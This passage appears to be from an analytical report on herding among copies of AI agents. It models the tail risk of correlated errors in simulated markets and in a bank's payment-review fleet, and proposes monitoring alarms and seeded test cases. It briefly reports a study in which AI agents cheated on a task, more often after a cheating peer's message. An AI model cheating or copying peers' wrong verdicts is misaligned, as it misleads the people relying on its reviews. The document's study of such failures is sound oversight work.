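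By contrast, a market rule that is too simple can produce tails that are too thin. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) used a language model to set the traits of 100 traders and moved the price in proportion to their combined orders. The resulting tails were thinner than those of the real crash. The paper attributes this to the proportional price rule and the absence of herding, since each trader kept the same strategy throughout a run.

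The second explanation is more convincing than the first, which is that real price impact grows less than proportionally with order size and that this fattens tails. The combined orders nearly followed a bell curve, so taking the square root of their size would thin the tails, lowering the excess kurtosis to about −1.4. A square-root rule also thins the tail in Wagner's model, where the fat tail comes from changes in the mix of traders, which this simulation ruled out.

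AI traders change strategy if they are allowed to. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), they reviewed their results every ten trading days and chose whether to switch trading styles, and their choices only partly matched theories of human behaviour. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders didn't produce the large bubbles that human traders do in experimental markets. Values of a2/b fitted to human markets, such as Wagner's for the DAX, are therefore a poor guide to markets with AI traders.

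In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, correlated trading was harmless when the shared information was accurate. But automated rules around the model can also cause harm. If a thousand copies each sell when losses reach 10%, they will sell together even if their forecasts differ. In the simulated wealth-management market of *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), making the automated rules less synchronised reduced market-wide forced selling, but using several AI providers did not.

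Searches up to December 2026 found no simulation that measures both how readily AI traders recruit one another and the tail index of the returns they produce. A researcher could measure both by running the same AI traders under a linear and a square-root price rule. If the 3/2 model applies, the tail index should be twice as high under the square-root rule, while the switching rates stay the same. The researcher would have to hide the price from the traders or account for its influence, because traders who react to the price would otherwise switch at different rates in the two markets.

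## Lowering the tail risk and monitoring it

The tail index in the running example is 2a2/b. Either doubling the rate at which copies return to checking (a2) or halving the rate at which they recruit each other (b) raises it from 4 to 8, but the two changes reduce the risk by different amounts.

### Comparing changes to the switching rates

A fair comparison keeps the error caused by a given share of checkers fixed. If the variance is g/x when a share x of the copies check, with g constant, then substituting x = (b/a1)u gives

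V = g × (a1/b)/u, so r0² = g × a1/b.

Doubling a2 leaves r0 unchanged, but halving b doubles r0². Wagner's long-run distribution of the fluctuation r then gives the chance of an error beyond the original five-sigma threshold of $500,000.

| Change | Average share checking | Tail index | Chance of exceeding $500,000 on a day, formula | Same chance, counting whole copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4 | 0.21% | 0.28% |
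| a1 halved | 9.5% | 4 | 0.056% | 0.077% |
| b halved | 5% | 8 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| a2 doubled | 9.5% | 8 | 0.00085% | 0.0020% |

The whole-copy count is more accurate when very few copies check. By that count, halving b makes such an error about 13 times rarer, and doubling a2 makes it about 140 times rarer. Errors this large nearly always happen on days when only a handful of copies check. The fleet now has fewer than five checkers on 1.9% of days. Halving b lowers that to 0.15%, and doubling a2 lowers it to 0.013%.

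The drawback of doubling a2 is that about 95 copies then check on an average day instead of 50. Halving a1, the rate at which checkers start following on their own, increases checking by the same amount but makes the large error only about four times rarer. When hardly any copies check, a1 has little effect because few checkers are left to start following, while a2 still brings in new ones. A bank that judged the two changes by the average share of checkers would think them equally good.

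### A minority that always checks

Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 copies always check. The variable u can then never fall below 38 × 0.01 = 0.38, so the standard deviation on any day is at most r0/√0.38, or about 1.6σ. The density of r gains the factor

e^(−0.38r²/(2r0²)),

which is a bell curve and eventually falls faster than any power law. The chance of an error above $500,000 drops to about 0.0008%, lower than with a doubled a2, although only 6% of copies check on average. This result doesn't require any other copy to imitate the ten.

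If the others imitate them, Kirman's rule predicts a much larger effect. *Herding interactions as an opportunity to prevent extreme events in financial markets* (Kononovicius and Gontis, 2014) shows that M agents with a fixed state add M × b to the spontaneous rate at which others switch to that state. Ten permanent checkers would raise the effective a2 sixfold and the average share of checkers to about 25%. In the paper's simulated market, one to eight traders who always traded on fundamental value made large price deviations much rarer. Kononovicius and Gontis concede that there is no agreed way to estimate that value, whereas a payment reviewer has documents to check.

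Some evidence suggests that a few individuals can lead many. *Control of the socio-economic systems using herding interactions* cites experiments in which four to ten people with secret instructions steered crowds of up to 200. AI agents are less predictable. De Marzo and colleagues needed 35 stubborn agents to tip a group of 50 in one case. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents could cheat on a task after reading a peer's message. An honest message lowered the share of DeepSeek agents that cheated from 78% to 45%, and a message from a cheating peer raised it to 98%. The two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did, whatever the peer wrote.

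The bank should therefore rely on the floor under u and treat any recruitment as a bonus. The floor depends on the share of permanent checkers, so a fleet of 100,000 copies would need 1,000 of them (1%). Withholding the log from these checkers is safest, because an instruction to ignore it may not work.

### Prompts that reduce conformity

In practice, lowering b means making copies respond less to one another, and an easy place to start is changing how the log is presented. In the music experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, listing songs by popularity instead of in random order increased the average divergence from independent judgement by 65% in 12 of the 13 models. Not putting the most common verdict at the top of the log may therefore reduce copying without any downside.

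Instructions to resist the group do have a cost. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open-weight models questions, first alone and then after telling them that other models unanimously disagreed. Four wrong peers reversed 23% of correct answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 71% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Hussain and Nielbo then scored six remedies on two measures:

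- **Resistance** is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong.
- **Receptivity** is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right.

The five remedies that required an immediate answer lay close to a single line on which more resistance meant less receptivity. Reflection, which prompts a model to reconsider its answer, was the strongest of the published methods. It raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Even a prompt that Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid the trade-off fell on the line. They argue that a confident wrong peer looks exactly like a confident right one, so an instruction can only change how much weight the model gives to both.

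At these rates, Reflection improves accuracy only if a copy correctly disagrees with the group about twice as often as it wrongly disagrees. If the copy and the group are equally accurate, the two cases are equally common, and Reflection makes the average verdict worse. The bank would then be accepting more everyday errors in exchange for a thinner tail. That can be sensible, but a test that measured only resistance would not detect the added errors.

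Wrong peers may also have more influence than right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers were unanimously wrong instead of divided, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned rose from 16% to 63%. When the peers were unanimously right instead of divided, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose only from 33% to 52%. Part of the gap is probably because the questions a model gets wrong are harder. Qu and colleagues conclude that systems should verify peers' answers instead of counting them.

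In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, reasoning before answering was the only remedy that avoided the trade-off between resistance and receptivity, and it did so only in subjects such as mathematics, where the models could work out the answer. There it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On a harder science test, where the models often failed to complete the derivation, it raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and read scripted peer messages, so stronger models may do better on hard questions.

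For the bank, this favours raising a2 over lowering b wherever a payment can be verified, for instance by matching an invoice to an order. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses a similar principle in its design for agent debates. Each agent derives the key steps again before it reads its peers, and considers only objections that identify a specific wrong number, formula or fact.

A single dissenter can also help, but only if it is right. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one correct dissenter in an otherwise wrong group reduced conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA, while a dissenter with a different wrong answer made almost no difference. A bank that appoints a copy to argue against every verdict would therefore gain little unless that copy checks the evidence.

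### Training in both directions

Training can do better than prompting if it teaches models both to resist wrong arguments and to accept correct ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist lost the ability to accept correct arguments, and models trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. A strong and a weak model trained this way also worked well as a team, whichever spoke first.

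*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made models more accurate but often widened the gap between their accuracy alone and their accuracy among peers. Including peers' answers in the training examples narrowed that gap by about four percentage points for larger models but widened it by about the same amount for the smallest ones. None of these studies measured b, so the bank can't assume that a method that halves conformity on a quiz also halves b in its fleet.

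### Measures against common causes

All the measures so far target copies imitating one another. If a new fraud pattern fools the model, a copy that opens the evidence will misread it as the others do, so permanent checkers won't help. Adding copies or varying their prompts also does little, because neither removes the errors that all copies share, as *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows.

Buying models from several providers may do little to lower the bank's tail risk, because different models still share difficult cases and bad inputs. If they all read the same log, they can also still copy one another.

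Checks that work differently from a language model are more promising. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends human review and rule-based checks. A rule that blocks any payment to an account opened yesterday doesn't depend on how a model reads the invoice. Releasing updates and new reference documents to a tenth of the copies at a time also limits how many copies a faulty update or document can affect at once.

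### What to monitor

The bank can set alarms on three measurements. The thresholds below are for the running example.

| Measurement | Threshold | Expected alarms | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies deciding from independent evidence | Fewer than 10 of 1,000 | 22 days a year, in clusters | Over 95% of these days bring no error above $500,000 |
| Correlation of errors on seeded test cases | Above 0.015 | About once in 25 years by chance | Harmless updates, and cases of uncertain difficulty |
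| Persistence of large errors | Above $300,000 on two consecutive days | About once in 14 months | Six times in seven, no error above $500,000 follows the next day |

The alarm for too few checkers would be on during about 99% of the days with errors above $500,000. A threshold of five would cut the alarms to seven days a year and still cover 86% of those high-error days. The count of independent checkers depends on how the bank defines checking. A copy that reads the log before glancing at the invoice is probably following, so the bank should count only verdicts that a copy records before it sees the log. The bank could also plant a few wrong log entries to test whether the copies it counts as checkers disagree with them.

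**Seeded cases** are test payments for which the bank knows the correct verdict. Suppose the bank sends 200 of them a month to 20 copies each, with the log hidden. It scores each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, subtracts the case's usual error rate, and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the products of these scores over all 38,000 pairs of copies that judged the same case. If nothing new affects the copies, the average varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√38,000, or about 0.005. If all 20 copies get a case wrong that copies usually get wrong 20% of the time, that case alone adds 0.02 to the average and triggers the alarm.

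Most false alarms will come from the baseline. If the bank estimated each case's usual error rate from only 100 earlier verdicts, sampling error alone would add about 0.01, so it needs closer to 1,000 verdicts per case. An update that halved the error rate on every case from 20% to 10% would also set off the alarm, because all copies would have changed together. The average error rate shows whether the change was an improvement.

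*Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous cases as a warning sign, which is easy to test with seeded cases. If copies normally split evenly on a payment, 20 independent copies would all agree only about twice in a million trials.

**Persistence.** Two consecutive days with errors above $300,000 occur about once in 14 months. If large errors were just as common but did not cluster, this would happen about once in 16 years. After such a pair, the chance of an error above $500,000 the next day is about 14%, compared with 0.21% on an ordinary day. A week-long wave of fraud would set off the same alarm without any copying. The number of checkers helps distinguish fraud from copying, since a fraud wave need not reduce it.

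An alarm is useful only if the bank can act on it quickly. If five copies are checking and the bank adds 50 more for the day, the day's standard deviation falls from 2.3σ to 0.7σ. Adding them only when the alarm is on would cost far less than keeping them all year.

These alarm frequencies depend on Kirman's rule describing the fleet. If the copies' response to the majority is steep enough to create two stable states, the fleet may switch without warning. The bank should then set the first threshold well above the tipping point in the measured response curve, even if this causes more false alarms.
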